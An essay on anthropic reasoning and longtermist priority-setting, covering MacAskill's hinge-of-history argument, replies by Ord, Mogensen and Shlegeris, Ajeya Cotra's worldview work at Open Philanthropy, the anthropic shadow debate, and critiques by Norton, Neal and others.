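MacAskill (2019) noticed in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that the longtermists he knew tended to hold two separate beliefs. The first was that the value of our actions depends mainly on their effects in the very long run. The second was that no time in history, past or future, is more influential than ours. He thought many of them gave the second a probability above 30%.

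He defines one time as more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist living then, to spend on direct work. The definition is about what one person can do, so a century full of great events could still be less influential than a quiet one with fewer people. It also depends on what people know. Hunter-gatherers may have had more effect on the growth of technology than anyone today, but they couldn't have known that inventing things was a good way to help the distant future.

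Two common views imply that our time is exceptional. The first is that we can destroy ourselves but aren't yet wise enough to be sure we won't, and that the danger will become very small if we get through this period. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this period the "time of perils". The second, which MacAskill associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, is that people will probably build superintelligent AI this century, and that whoever or whatever controls it will determine everything that happens afterwards.

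MacAskill thought both views needed much better evidence than they had. Civilisation might last a trillion years, or ten billion centuries, until the last stars form. Even if the chance of that is only 0.01%, civilisation's expected length is a million centuries. Only one century can be the most influential, so the chance that it is ours, before looking at any evidence, is one in a million. If the most influential century had to fall in the first tenth of that time, the chance would be one in 100,000.

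Raising a probability from one in 100,000 to one in ten takes evidence that is more than 10,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill compared this with a ratio of about 3 for a medical trial that only just reaches statistical significance, and 100 for what statisticians call decisive evidence. He also guessed that people in about one century out of a hundred, such as during the Reformation or the world wars, would have had strong reasons to think they were at the hinge. Having such reasons would then be about 100 times more likely at the hinge than at other times, which only raises the probability from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. His own estimate was between 0.1% and 1%, though he said it felt "very made-up".

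MacAskill thought we should be suspicious of any reasoning that puts us at the most important moment in history, because a mistake in the reasoning is more likely than our being there. Similarly, if you dealt a pack of cards and they came out in perfect order, you would suspect that nobody had shuffled them, even though you would accept a jumbled order that was just as improbable.

In March 2020 MacAskill corrected the calculation, because dividing one by the average number of centuries gives the wrong probability. If civilisation lasts *n* centuries, the chance that ours is the most influential is one in *n*, which he noted follows from SSA. Suppose civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting ten billion centuries and otherwise lasts 3,000. The average is about a million, but the chance that a random century is the most influential is about one in 3,000, because civilisation almost certainly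 lasts only that long. The correction also makes his opponents' position look worse, since they believe both that we are at the hinge and that a vast future depends on us. If that future lasts ten billion centuries, the chance that ours is the most influential is one in ten billion.

### Which starting point?

Toby Ord replied in a comment on MacAskill's post that the argument's conclusion depended mostly on its starting probability, and that this probability was wrong. Human extinction and the permanent victory of one set of values can each happen only once. If either happens early, it can't happen later, so it is more likely to happen in an early century than a late one.

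Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, which also puts the risk from an eleventh nuclear close call at about 8% if people survived the first ten. If an event hasn't happened in *n* centuries, the rule gives a probability of 1 ÷ (*n* + 2) that it happens in the next one. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the probability for this century is one in 2,002. Ord thought it better to count lives than centuries, because the population was very small for most of the past. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, which raises the probability to about one in 20. He slightly preferred another version of the rule, which halves both probabilities.

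The choice of starting point makes an enormous difference to how much evidence you need.

| Starting probability | How strong the evidence must be to reach 10% | Probability after evidence with a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 111,000 to 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 2,002 (Laplace, by centuries) | 222 to 1 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 20 (Laplace, by lives) | 2 to 1 | 84% |

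MacAskill answered that Laplace's rule gives silly results for similar questions. It would give the first human a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow. If only three people ever lived, their chances of being the most influential would add up to three quarters, when they should add up to one. The result also depends on whether you start counting from the first humans, the first farms or the Industrial Revolution.

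Ord replied that he wouldn't use the rule for something like strength, only for events that can happen just once or where nobody knows how many people there will be. He also admitted that, awkwardly, the rule implied only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that humanity would get through its first 2,000 centuries without the event.

MacAskill and Ord disagree about how long the future can stay undecided. MacAskill's uniform prior gives the 900,000th century the same chance as ours of being the decisive one. Laplace's rule puts the chance that another million centuries pass without a decisive event at only about 0.2%. Ord objected that MacAskill's approach almost rules out human extinction in the next century, and he compared it to the presumptuous philosopher, who is sure about physics without doing any experiments. This is a good objection, but Ord's figure of one in 20 is also questionable, since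 it becomes a hundred times smaller if you count centuries instead of lives, and he concedes that choosing a prior is "a bit of an art".

Another commenter thought Ord's prior only made our influence likely in worlds with a short future, where there is less to influence. Ord noted that his prior resembles the one behind Richard Gott's version of the doomsday argument, which makes a future ten times as large about a tenth as likely. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds the same amount to the expected number of future people, and the total is infinite. This preserves the expected value of preventing extinction, but it relies on enormous, very improbable futures and fails if there is some limit on how many people there can be.

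### Importance as evidence of doom

Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* came out in the same month as MacAskill's post. Mogensen starts from the same surprise but takes it as evidence that humanity will soon die out. He defines your "importance" as the largest expected difference that any action open to you could make to the total value of history. You can be important in this sense even if you do nothing, or if humanity dies out despite your efforts.

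In his example, 10 billion people live during the time of perils, and they are the most important people who ever live. They make up 10% of all humans if the total is 100 billion, but only 0.01% if it is 100 trillion. Under SSA, you are therefore 1,000 times more likely to be one of them if the total is the smaller one. Someone who began with 95% confidence in the larger total ends up with about 2% after learning that they are one of these people.

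This seems to be the ordinary doomsday argument with importance in place of birth rank, so SIA should cancel it in the same way. But Mogensen thinks importance is better evidence. Exactly one person occupies your place and time whichever total is right, and he argues that once you know this, your birth rank adds no further evidence but your importance still does.

That works only if people who already know when they live would still find their importance more surprising if the future is long. Suppose the 10 billion important people could come at any point in history. The chance that you are one of them is then 10% if 100 billion people ever live and 0.01% if 100 trillion do, so your importance still favours the short future by 1,000 to 1. But if the important people always come among the first 100 billion, and you know you are in that group, your chance of being important is 10% however many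 people come later. You then can't infer anything from your importance about how long humanity will last.

Buck Shlegeris (2020), an AI safety researcher, made a closely related point about MacAskill's argument in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*. He thought the surprising thing was that we seem to be so early. If roughly a tenth of the first 100 billion people are alive now, being in the most influential century is only ten times as surprising as being among those 100 billion. It also makes sense that early people would have more influence, because a disaster on one planet can kill everyone, whereas settlements scattered across the galaxies would be too far apart for any single disaster to reach them all. So anyone who thinks our position is too good to be true should doubt that we are really early, perhaps because the future is short or because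 we live in a simulation.

This seems to be the best reply to MacAskill, and it makes his argument depend on the unresolved dispute about SSA and SIA. A follower of SIA isn't surprised to be early, because the extra weight SIA gives to populous worlds offsets the low chance of being early in one. Someone who rejects the doomsday argument on those grounds can't dismiss our apparent influence just because so few people in a long history would have it.

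Shlegeris also thought the argument counted against saving. If investing for the very long term works, early people have extraordinary influence simply because their money has longer to grow, and the argument implies that we shouldn't expect to be that influential.

MacAskill agreed that our early position justified a very large change from his starting probability. He also told Shlegeris that the surprise had changed some of his beliefs. For example, he no longer thought the existential risk from nuclear war this century was as high as 0.1%.

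MacAskill then revised the argument for a book on Parfit's legacy. The new version, *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, came out in 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry *Hinge of history*. It considers whether we are among the most influential *people*, and it omits the original post's argument that people who seem to live at the hinge are especially likely to be in a simulation. A response on the forum, *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, expresses regret that MacAskill no longer gives figures for his starting or final probabilities. Harris, who summarised the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, concludes from it that "the case for investment remains strong".

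### What has progress in AI added?

In 2019 MacAskill complained that the case for the hinge rested on informal arguments about future events, with little data and few trends behind them. His complaint no longer fits the evidence about AI. By 2026 AI systems could do long and difficult professional work, and researchers had several years of measurements of how quickly the systems were improving. If you think such progress is 100 times as likely in the decisive century as in any other, the last column of the table gives your new probability. Someone who started at one in a million is still far below 10%, while someone who started with Ord's one in 20 is now fairly confident that this century is the decisive one.

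But this is mainly evidence that powerful AI will arrive soon. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI's arrival will determine the rest of history, or whether donors can affect the outcome. MacAskill had pointed out that if you can't believe we live at the most influential time ever, you should reject the story about superintelligence that implies it. Someone could still take that position in 2026 by accepting that very capable machines are close but denying that the first of them will permanently determine the future.

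Staying at one in a million is hard, though. People can build the first superintelligent AI in only one century, and if they do it in this one, we are in an unusual position however long the future lasts. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that they build it this century, a 20% chance that it permanently settles what happens afterwards, and a 50% chance that we can influence the result. Multiplying these gives 8%. To get back to one in a million, you would have to be almost certain that at least one of the three is false, and general scepticism about special moments doesn't seem strong enough to justify that.

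An extra dollar may do little good even when the stakes are high. In the comments on MacAskill's post, Carl Shulman argued that 1960 was quite plausibly a better time for a single altruist to work on reducing extinction risk. The founders of computer science had already discussed intelligent machines, but almost nobody was working on the dangers. He expected each person's influence to fall as more longtermists joined in. Many more people work on AI safety now than in 2019, so by MacAskill's definition the present could be less influential than 2019, even though the danger looks more immediate.

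Progress in AI also more directly affects whether to spend or save. If the decisive period is the next twenty years, money that a foundation saves for the twenty-second century will arrive too late to help, though waiting three years for better research projects could still make sense. That choice depends far more on when powerful AI will arrive than on how many centuries the universe will last.

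### Why did a funder study the doomsday argument?

Open Philanthropy, which expected to give away billions of dollars, approached these questions differently, as part of deciding how to divide its money among three "worldviews". Ajeya Cotra, who worked on questions that would help with that decision, discussed it in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, a podcast interview that 80,000 Hours published on 19 January 2021. 80,000 Hours gives careers advice to effective altruists, and Open Philanthropy was its largest donor. Cotra describes the worldviews as mixtures of moral commitments, practical habits and beliefs about the world.

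The first worldview focuses on helping people alive today and in the next few generations. The second also includes animals, and its supporters mostly focus on them because they are numerous and often cheap to help. Supporters of the third, longtermism, think the future could be 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present, so they nearly always prefer a small chance of protecting the future to a certain benefit now. Cotra studied the doomsday and simulation arguments because both suggest the future might be much smaller than it looks, which would weaken the case for funding longtermist work.

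She first considered whether people could settle other planets. Open Philanthropy didn't think a long human future on Earth was enough to make preventing extinction the top priority. If the risk of extinction stays high in every century, surviving this one achieves little, because a later disaster will probably kill everyone anyway. The case for longtermism is stronger if humanity eventually spreads beyond Earth and becomes very hard to destroy.

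Cotra read the available research and interviewed people who had thought about space travel. She came to doubt that longtermists should rely on biological humans reaching other stars. Humans would need enormous ships, which dust could wreck at high speed, and no one on Earth would make money from the voyage. Small craft carrying computers looked much more practical, if the computers could run human minds or a flexible artificial intelligence. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summed up her findings as roughly even odds that it could be done. That only halves the expected size of the future, which makes no practical difference when comparing numbers with thirty zeros.

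The doomsday and simulation arguments could reduce it by much more. But the doomsday argument depends on SSA, and Cotra leaned towards SIA, which cancels the argument. She said she leaned that way partly because she wanted a normal conclusion.

But she didn't like SIA's other implications. SIA gives extra weight to worlds that contain more people with your exact experiences, so under it Wiblin should be certain that the universe is full of copies of himself having that same conversation.

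She took the simulation argument seriously too. Like Tomasik, whose essay is on the episode's reading list, she thought that even a modest chance of simulations would greatly reduce the future's importance relative to the present. She found it hard to justify a probability small enough to ignore.

Cotra never turned any of this into an estimate for Open Philanthropy to use. She told Wiblin that she "gave up on this project" because she didn't want to do all the work needed to reach particular conclusions and publish them. Wiblin said that the simulation argument should probably affect his priorities somewhat, but that he didn't understand how and wouldn't change his plans because of it. Cotra said she was in a very similar place and still expected to spend most of her energy on reducing existential risk.

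She did suggest one way the simulation argument might matter for AI. If someone is simulating us for a purpose, perhaps we should ask what they want before deciding whose goals an AI should serve. She had no answer and said she wasn't the right person to look for one. But she thought the whole subject might be the most neglected question in priority-setting relative to its importance, and she wanted to fund people to work on it.

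### Dividing the money

Even with a precise estimate of the future's size, Open Philanthropy would still have had to decide how much to give to each worldview. Cotra described three ways of deciding, and she favoured a mixture. A funder could give everything to the worldview under which the most is at stake, which in practice means longtermism, divide the money according to how plausible it finds each worldview, or use what she called fairness agreements.

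A fairness agreement works as if each worldview were a person who receives a third of the money before learning anything about the world. The three might agree to help whoever turned out to have the best opportunities. If the world were very safe, with perhaps a one in ten million chance that an asteroid would kill everyone and no other serious threats, the longtermist would give money to the others. In return, the longtermist would get more than a third if the world were dangerous.

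It is hard to decide how little the three people should know when they make the agreement. Suppose they bargain at the beginning of time, without knowing how big the universe is. The longtermist would give up nearly everything in small universes to have more money in the largest possible one. Our universe contains many stars, but it could have contained far more, so the longtermist might have given up almost all the money here. The usual longtermist argument also starts from the idea that value grows in proportion to size, but it reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

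Cotra didn't think Open Philanthropy should follow this reasoning fully. She suggested, very tentatively, that fairness agreements might govern about a quarter of the money, and that only part of that quarter should depend on bargains at the beginning of time. The rest of that quarter could depend on simpler comparisons. For example, the foundation could give more to animals if its staff found that chickens were easier to help than they had first expected.

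By the time of the interview, Open Philanthropy was moving away from a strict division into three. Cotra described a system that might have 10 or 20 categories, each with its own estimate of how much good a dollar would do. Staff would also consider how strange the goal seemed, how soon they could tell whether the work was succeeding, and how easily they might be fooling themselves. She thought a project to make vaccines faster did well on these tests, and that paying inexperienced people to study machine learning, in the hope that they would go on to do AI safety research, did worse. Under this system, staff decided by arguing about each category rather than by applying a formula, so an anthropic discount would not automatically change the budget.

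### The train to crazy town

In a 2014 talk, Bostrom used the term "crucial consideration" for an idea that would overturn our conclusions about what to do, rather than slightly adjust them. One crucial consideration can reverse another. For example, voting may seem pointless because your vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but it may be worthwhile after all because the result will affect millions of people. MacAskill uses the term in his 2019 post to argue for saving money to donate later. Population ethics and the risk from AI came as major surprises to people who wanted to improve the future, and he expects more surprises of that size, which donors will know about if they wait.

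The doomsday and simulation arguments are both possible crucial considerations for longtermists. Cotra, who has looked for such considerations, compares the process to riding a train to "crazy town". People who focus on the present get off before the stop where preventing extinction is all that matters. Longtermists stay on, but later stops include the doomsday argument, the simulation argument and infinite ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes in a universe with infinitely many people.

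Cotra was most committed to longtermism before she began the project. Giving the far future so much weight had seemed strange to her, but she had told herself that she was failing to appreciate large numbers. Then she followed similar reasoning further and reached conclusions she wasn't willing to act on. After that, she had more sympathy for people who had stopped following the reasoning one step earlier.

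An argument can make people uncomfortable and still be right, and Cotra doesn't claim otherwise. She argues that if you get off the train because the next stop is too strange, you can't criticise others for getting off sooner for the same reason. That is a reason to be patient with colleagues who disagree, and perhaps to let them control some of the budget, but it doesn't determine how much. Wiblin gave a different reason for getting off. He said that strange conclusions didn't bother him, but that he couldn't see how thinking more about these ones would change what he did. That reason applies much less to ordinary longtermism, which recommends some definite projects.

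Joseph Carlsmith followed these arguments further. He had written a report for Open Philanthropy on how much computing power it would take to match the human brain, and his Oxford thesis, *A Stranger Priority?*, considers simulations, anthropic reasoning and infinite ethics together. The title suggests that following the reasoning behind longtermism far enough may lead to priorities even stranger than the distant future. Carlsmith discussed the same problems with 80,000 Hours in 2023. He doesn't propose that anyone reorganise their giving around an answer. His practical advice from infinite ethics is mostly to help civilisation survive and become wiser, as many longtermists were already trying to do, so that people who understand these questions better can deal with them.

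### What actually changed?

No funder or careers adviser appears to have said publicly that the doomsday argument, the simulation argument or the anthropic shadow changed any budget, grant or recommendation. The interview with Cotra is the most likely place to find such a statement, but she describes a project she abandoned and a change in her own attitude.

Cotra is much more specific about why Open Philanthropy spent money on AI. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's leaders, drew on conversations with technical advisers to estimate at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. That estimate was an important part of the case for making AI a focus area and giving it so much of senior staff's time. In 2018 and early 2019, the foundation was planning to give away much more money each year and had to choose where most of the increase would go. Cotra says the arrival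 date of transformative AI was basically the most urgent factual question that could affect the budget. She spent two years on that question and finished her work on it.

Her answer supported the existing policy. She put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 12% to 15%, and her median date was between 2050 and 2060. Karnofsky went on to argue publicly that we may live in the most important century humanity will ever have, according to The New York Times' *Transcript* of his interview with Ezra Klein. So at least one of Open Philanthropy's leaders was not persuaded by MacAskill's one-in-a-million figure.

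There is a better case that the hinge-of-history debate affected what people did with their money, but the evidence is thin. The contents list for 80,000 Hours' January 2020 interview with MacAskill, *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), includes a section on the question. That same month, an EA Forum post about a long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, linked to MacAskill's argument. Two posts that June also linked to it, and their titles describe problems and careers "beyond" 80,000 Hours' existing priorities. None of this shows that a donor saved money they would otherwise have spent, or that anyone chose a different career.

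MacAskill wasn't asking for a drastic change. When Shulman pointed out in the comments that effective altruists were already investing most of what they had, MacAskill replied that he favoured a mixture of work on near-term risks and investment for later. Shulman estimated that they spent perhaps 1% to 2% of their total resources each year, or less, if you counted the money and working lives of people who had yet to join. MacAskill agreed that they were mainly investing, but thought that nobody had planned this and that it was largely because it was hard to find enough people to manage more spending.

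Effective altruists paid people to study these arguments. Mogensen and Thomas did much of their work on anthropic reasoning at the Global Priorities Institute, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund. But the money supported a broad programme of research on how to do the most good, and anthropic reasoning was a minor topic within it.

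## Were the conclusions held with more confidence than the theory supports?

Philosophers still disagree about SSA and SIA, so anyone who is very sure of a conclusion that follows from only one of them is probably too sure. The best evidence that rationalists and effective altruists made this mistake is that many of them seem to have accepted the anthropic shadow for years without checking.

### How people took Thomas's paper

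In September 2024 Eli Rose posted a link to Thomas's paper on the EA Forum. Rose was more than 80% confident of eventually agreeing with the whole paper, and called this a significant change of mind. Rose wrote that effective altruists often talked about the anthropic shadow socially "in a way that assumes the validity of the concept", and thought it would be an interesting fact about their culture if the concept was wrong for purely logical reasons.

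A commenter called trammell explained that people in these circles, the commenter included, could be quick to believe something because it sounded reasonable and because thoughtful people who had spent longer on it seemed to believe it. This didn't prove they were too quick, since nobody can check every argument and anyone who relies on other people will sometimes be wrong. The commenter also praised effective altruists for paying people like Thomas to examine their background assumptions. That praise isn't quite independent, since trammell was a research affiliate at Thomas's institute.

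Deferring to others is harder to excuse when a refutation is already available. One commenter, Habryka, asked how the paper differed from earlier posts by Toby Crisford and Jessica Taylor, which he found much clearer. Another, trammell, hadn't known about either post, and a third was amazed that Crisford's had received only 28 votes. But Owen Cotton-Barratt had read Crisford's post and remained unsure. He had always found the anthropic shadow "fishy" without working out why, and he thought Thomas was the first to explain why the arguments on both sides seem to work.

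The EA Forum's entry on the anthropic shadow, last edited in July 2022, presents the effect as real. It defines the shadow as a bias that makes people underestimate the risk of extinction, and credits Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom with a model that corrects for it. Crisford had posted his critique more than five weeks before that edit. The critique appears in the list of posts under the entry, but the definition doesn't mention any disagreement.

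Readers of the 2010 paper would also have struggled to see what its conclusion depended on. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, searched it quickly and found no mention of reference classes or any rule such as SSA.

Some commenters tested the new paper before accepting it. Will Howard described a game in which you draw balls from a jar and die if you draw a red one. After many rounds, you can either draw again or accept a 10% chance of death. He argued that survivors should ignore their own record, because only people who have drawn no red balls get to choose. Finnveden asked him which of the paper's claims he was rejecting. Howard reconsidered, simulated the game in a program, and withdrew the objection because survivors did best when they updated on their record in the ordinary way.

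Finnveden raised a subtler problem. Suppose the risk of extinction at the end of the first period of history is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 10, and you find these equally likely. You then find yourself alive in the second and last period. If there is only one planet, the probability of the higher risk falls from 50% to 36% under both SSA and SIA. A complete anthropic shadow would leave it at 50%. With two planets, Finnveden calculated, the probability falls to 36% under SIA but only to 38.5% under SSA. In reply, trammell persuaded Finnveden that this small gap is what remains of the doomsday argument and has nothing to do with our inability to observe our own extinction.

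The blogger Scott Alexander still thought the anthropic shadow might hold if there are many inhabited planets and you accept a strange reference class, which seemed to him necessary for doing anthropic reasoning at all. In reply, trammell said this would require a rule that nobody had argued for and that most people would probably find stranger than SSA or SIA.

The thread supports Rose's claim about casual conversation, but it is weak evidence of how common the mistake was, because people who comment on a post about the anthropic shadow are likely to be unusually interested in it. No commenter in the thread named a decision or published estimate that had gone wrong because somebody believed in the idea.

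### Which conclusions survive which theory?

The anthropic shadow is less well supported than the other conclusions because it fails under both main theories. The table compares it with the doomsday argument, Grace's argument that most of the Great Filter lies ahead, and Tomasik's argument that the possibility of simulations makes work for the far future less valuable. The last column covers approaches such as Armstrong's, which guide decisions without assigning anthropic probabilities.

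| Conclusion | SSA | SIA | Decision-based approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday argument | Holds if later people are in your reference class | Fails | You bet as if it holds only if you care about average welfare |
| Late filter | Holds only as a form of the doomsday argument | Holds strongly, unless you count simulated observers | You bet as if it holds if you care about total welfare |
| Simulation discount | Small if simulations are uncertain and you count only your own world | Large | Large if you count what all your copies achieve |
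| Anthropic shadow | Fails, except with many planets and a narrow reference class | Fails | Fails if you care about total welfare |

You can't hold all four conclusions at full strength, because the doomsday argument needs SSA and Grace's argument for a late filter gets most of its support from SIA. Finnveden suggested that you might defend the anthropic shadow by limiting your reference class to people who live at the same stage of their civilisation's history as you do. But that excludes people in our future, so the doomsday argument no longer works.

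A commenter called quila showed how the last column works for the anthropic shadow. Suppose you always consider a high and a low rate of disasters equally likely. If many worlds exist, your choice takes effect in every world where you are still alive, and there are far more of those if the rate is low. So you should mostly act as if the rate is low, as you would if your survival had convinced you that it was.

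More generally, Finnveden thought it was rarely a good idea to assume the validity of anything in which anthropic reasoning plays an important part, because these are "very much not settled areas". He added that readers may do this without noticing. In his view, both "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" and the grabby aliens model rely on strong anthropic assumptions that are easy to miss.

### What doubt about the theory does to the numbers

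You can take an anthropic argument seriously without accepting its full force. Suppose you begin with even odds between a short and a long future. If the doomsday argument is valid, it multiplies the odds on the short future by 1,000. If it isn't, nothing changes. You think there is a 30% chance that it is valid. Then:

- probability of a short future = 0.3 × 99.9% + 0.7 × 50% ≈ 65%

A rise from 50% to 65% is worth noticing, but 65% is far below 99.9%. If the factor were a billion instead of a thousand, the result would still be 65%, because the first term can never be more than 30%. The result therefore depends much more on whether the argument is valid than on whether the long future contains trillions or quadrillions of people.

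Averaging limits an update less when the starting probability is very low. Suppose you give a late filter one chance in a thousand and have only 10% confidence in SIA. Under SIA, odds of 100 million to one make the late filter almost certain, so the average comes to about 10%, a hundred times the probability you started with.

Not everyone accepts this kind of averaging. One difficulty is that when you get more evidence, the answer depends on whether you update before or after averaging. Suppose that after reaching a 65% probability of a short future, you make a discovery about space travel that is 1,000 times as likely if the future is long. You could update under each view separately and then average again. If the doomsday argument is valid, the discovery cancels its effect and the probability of a short future returns to 50%. If it isn't, the probability falls to 0.1%. The new average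 is about 15%. But you could also treat 65% as an ordinary probability and update it directly, which gives about 0.2%.

The second method implies that the discovery should also reduce your confidence in the doomsday argument, from 30% to about 0.2%, just as a failed prediction would reduce your confidence in a scientific theory. But SSA is a rule about how to reason, and a discovery about space travel doesn't seem to be evidence against such a rule. If it isn't, you are left with the first method, under which your doubts about philosophy keep the probability of a short future high even when you have strong evidence against one.

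People who prefer decision-based approaches have a more basic objection, that there is no correct anthropic probability to average. They could average the value of actions instead, but then they need to choose whether to average ratios or benefits. In the example with a 50% chance that somebody runs a billion simulations, long-term work was worth 5 × 10^18 times as much as short-term work if you counted only your own world, and 2 × 10^10 times as much if you counted all your copies. If you give the two views equal weight, averaging the ratios gives 2.5 × 10^18. Averaging the benefits before comparing them gives 3 × 10^10, because short-term benefits are so much larger when you count copies. The two answers differ by a factor of almost 100 million, and being equally unsure about both views doesn't determine which to use.

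### Is ignorance a kind of probability?

Some critics think the whole debate starts from a mistake. The philosopher of science Norton (2010) argues in *Cosmic Confusions* that people who use probabilities in this debate confuse a lack of evidence for something with evidence against it.

Norton concludes that complete ignorance needs a different kind of logic from ordinary probability. Suppose you know nothing about the value of some positive number. You might say that it is as likely to lie between 0 and 1 as between 1 and 2. But you know nothing about its square root either, so the square root is also as likely to lie between 0 and 1 as between 1 and 2, which means the original number is as likely to lie between 0 and 1 as between 1 and 4. The range from 1 to 2 now has the same support as the range from 1 to 4, which contains it. If you keep changing the scale, every range gets the same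 support, however wide it is. Ordinary probabilities can't do this, because they have to add up to one.

He thinks the doomsday argument depends entirely on this mistake. If a process will last *T* years and you have no idea when in its life you are observing it, the usual approach gives each year a probability of 1 ÷ *T*. A longer process gives each year a smaller probability, so your observation counts against a longer process. But you only meant that you had no reason to prefer one year to another. If you give every year the same neutral support, the process's survival until now shows only that it didn't end earlier, and you have no reason to expect an early end.

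Norton makes a similar complaint about the simulation argument. He says that if your evidence doesn't favour your being one person over another, grouping many simulated people together doesn't give you strong support for being one of them. The ace of hearts has a probability of 1 in 52 only if somebody shuffles the pack and deals, and nothing like this assigned us our places in the world.

Norton's diagnosis works well against Gott's version of the doomsday argument but less well against Leslie's. Norton assumes we have no information about how long the process usually lasts. He grants that an oak tree is different, because we know oaks live for 400 to 500 years. Leslie's prior probabilities also contain information. Norton can still object to how Leslie calculates the chance of having our birth rank, but he can't say that Leslie began in complete ignorance.

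Norton also allows that facts about a bet can justify using probabilities, even when nothing is physically random. That seems to cover Bostrom's dungeon, where a bookmaker could exploit prisoners with the wrong level of confidence. Norton acknowledges that nobody has a complete logic that can express both ignorance and evidence against something. A foundation that has to divide its money between the present and the far future can't wait for such a logic, although he would reply that an invented number is no better.

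### Using everything you remember

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, the statistician Neal (2006) keeps ordinary probability and rejects SSA and SIA. He finds it absurd that an ethical judgement about who counts as human should affect whether we expect our descendants to colonise the galaxy. In his example, if archaeologists discovered that an extra 100 billion people had lived in ancient China, our birth rank would be higher and the odds of colonising the galaxy would double, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500.

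He also runs the doomsday argument backwards. In his example, an asteroid is about to kill everyone, and you are alone on South Georgia, on the far side of the Earth from the impact, so you will be the last human to die. By the same logic, this is evidence that few people have ever lived, and you should wonder whether the history books are fakes. It is strange that your position on an island should count against the historical records at all, even if, as a defender could reply, they are strong enough to withstand it.

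Neal's alternative is full non-indexical conditioning, the third rule that Grace considered. You ask how probable each theory makes it that somebody exists with exactly your memories, and ignore which observer you are. The rule doesn't require a reference class. If a theory implies twice as many people who might have had your memories, it is about twice as likely that one of them does, so the rule usually gives the same results as SIA. Under this rule, the doomsday argument fails because the number of people born after you doesn't affect the probability that someone with your memories was born when you were.

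Neal responds to the presumptuous philosopher problem by arguing that it is sometimes sensible to favour theories with more observers. For example, Marochnik proposed in 1983 that Earth-like planets can form only at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy, and the Sun seemed to be at about that distance. Suppose a tenth of the galaxy's stars are in the right region, and that this theory starts out as likely as a rival on which such planets form everywhere. Under SSA, learning that the Sun is in the region favours Marochnik's theory by ten to one, because its location would be a coincidence on the rival theory. Under SIA or Neal's rule, the odds stay even, because the rival theory also predicts ten times as many observers.

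Neal compares this to finding a fish in an acidic lake. To learn whether that kind of fish lives only in acidic lakes, you have to look in a lake that isn't acidic. Similarly, finding life on a planet in the special region doesn't show whether there is life outside that region. This is a convincing case for ignoring the coincidence. But Neal thinks we can't draw a clear conclusion when the theories disagree about the size of the universe, as they do in Bostrom's example.

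Neal's rule also has a problem in an infinite universe. If the universe contains exact duplicates of you, every theory predicts that somebody has your memories, so you can't learn anything from your memories. Neal estimates that there are at least 10^(30 billion) possible sets of human memories and no more than about 10^42 observers in the part of the universe we can see, so a duplicate would require a vastly larger universe. He mostly sets aside a universe that large as too extreme to reason about safely, though he acknowledges that a leading theory of the early universe favours an infinite one.

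When Neal applies his rule to the absence of visible alien civilizations, he still finds some reason for pessimism about our future, though less than the doomsday argument gives. He believes this pessimism follows from what astronomers have observed and not from anthropic reasoning. That is a little generous to his method, since Grace derived a late filter from the same rule.

### Did anyone draw you at random?

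Ape in the coat, who had accused Karlin of believing in magic, thinks more generally that anthropic paradoxes come from misusing probability, as the title of *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (2023) suggests. In this critic's view, the usual mistake is to treat oneself as a random sample when nobody took a sample.

Suppose two people are in a room and someone tosses a fair coin. On tails they both get a blue jacket, and on heads only one of them does, picked at random. If you get a jacket, you should think tails twice as likely as heads, because you might have ended up without one. But you could never have found yourself not existing, so it's a mistake to treat your existence as evidence in the same way. The doomsday argument rests on the same mistake, because it requires that you could have been born at any point in human history. You could only have been born to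 your own parents, and they weren't alive in the Stone Age.

The self-sampling assumption doesn't require a real lottery, so the absence of one doesn't refute Bostrom. But he does need to explain why we should reason as if there had been one.

His best reason is that we need a rule like this to learn from observations in a big universe. A blogger who defends SIA makes a similar point against Ape in the coat in *Debate With Ape In The Coat About Anthrpics*. In the example, you wake on each of 100 billion days, with no memory of the others, and roll a million-sided die. If a coin fell heads, every die is rigged to show 483,333. If it fell tails, the dice are fair. One day you roll 483,333. Surely you should now be almost certain that the coin fell heads. But even with fair dice, you would roll that number on about 100,000 of the days. According to the blogger, Ape in the coat thinks your experience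 can't favour either result when both make it practically certain that you will have it at some point.

The blogger also gives a simpler example, in which you wake on every day of a four-year period, again without remembering the other days. You get a cake every day except 29 February, when somebody stabs you in the eye. It seems reasonable to wake up thinking that today will probably be fine. On the view the blogger attributes to Ape in the coat, you can't give that thought a probability, because you will certainly wake on both kinds of day.

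Ape in the coat felt that the blogger's account misrepresented some of these views, so it may not state the position fairly. But the die is a hard case for anyone who wants to do without a rule like SSA or SIA. It doesn't support the doomsday argument, though, because SSA, SIA and Neal's rule all lead to the same conclusion about the die. You can reject the idea that we are random draws from all of human history and still think that today is probably not 29 February.

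### How much did people actually claim?

The charge of overconfidence is much less convincing against the people who did most to develop these arguments. In his doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, Bostrom set out to identify the assumptions the doomsday argument needs beyond SSA, and suggested alternative conclusions. Yudkowsky published his trilemma as a problem he couldn't solve, and Cotra gave up on her estimate of the future's size. *An Intro to Anthropic Reasoning using the ‘Boy or Girl Paradox’*, a post for beginners, warns that the doomsday argument is "not a settled question" and that informed people disagree about it.

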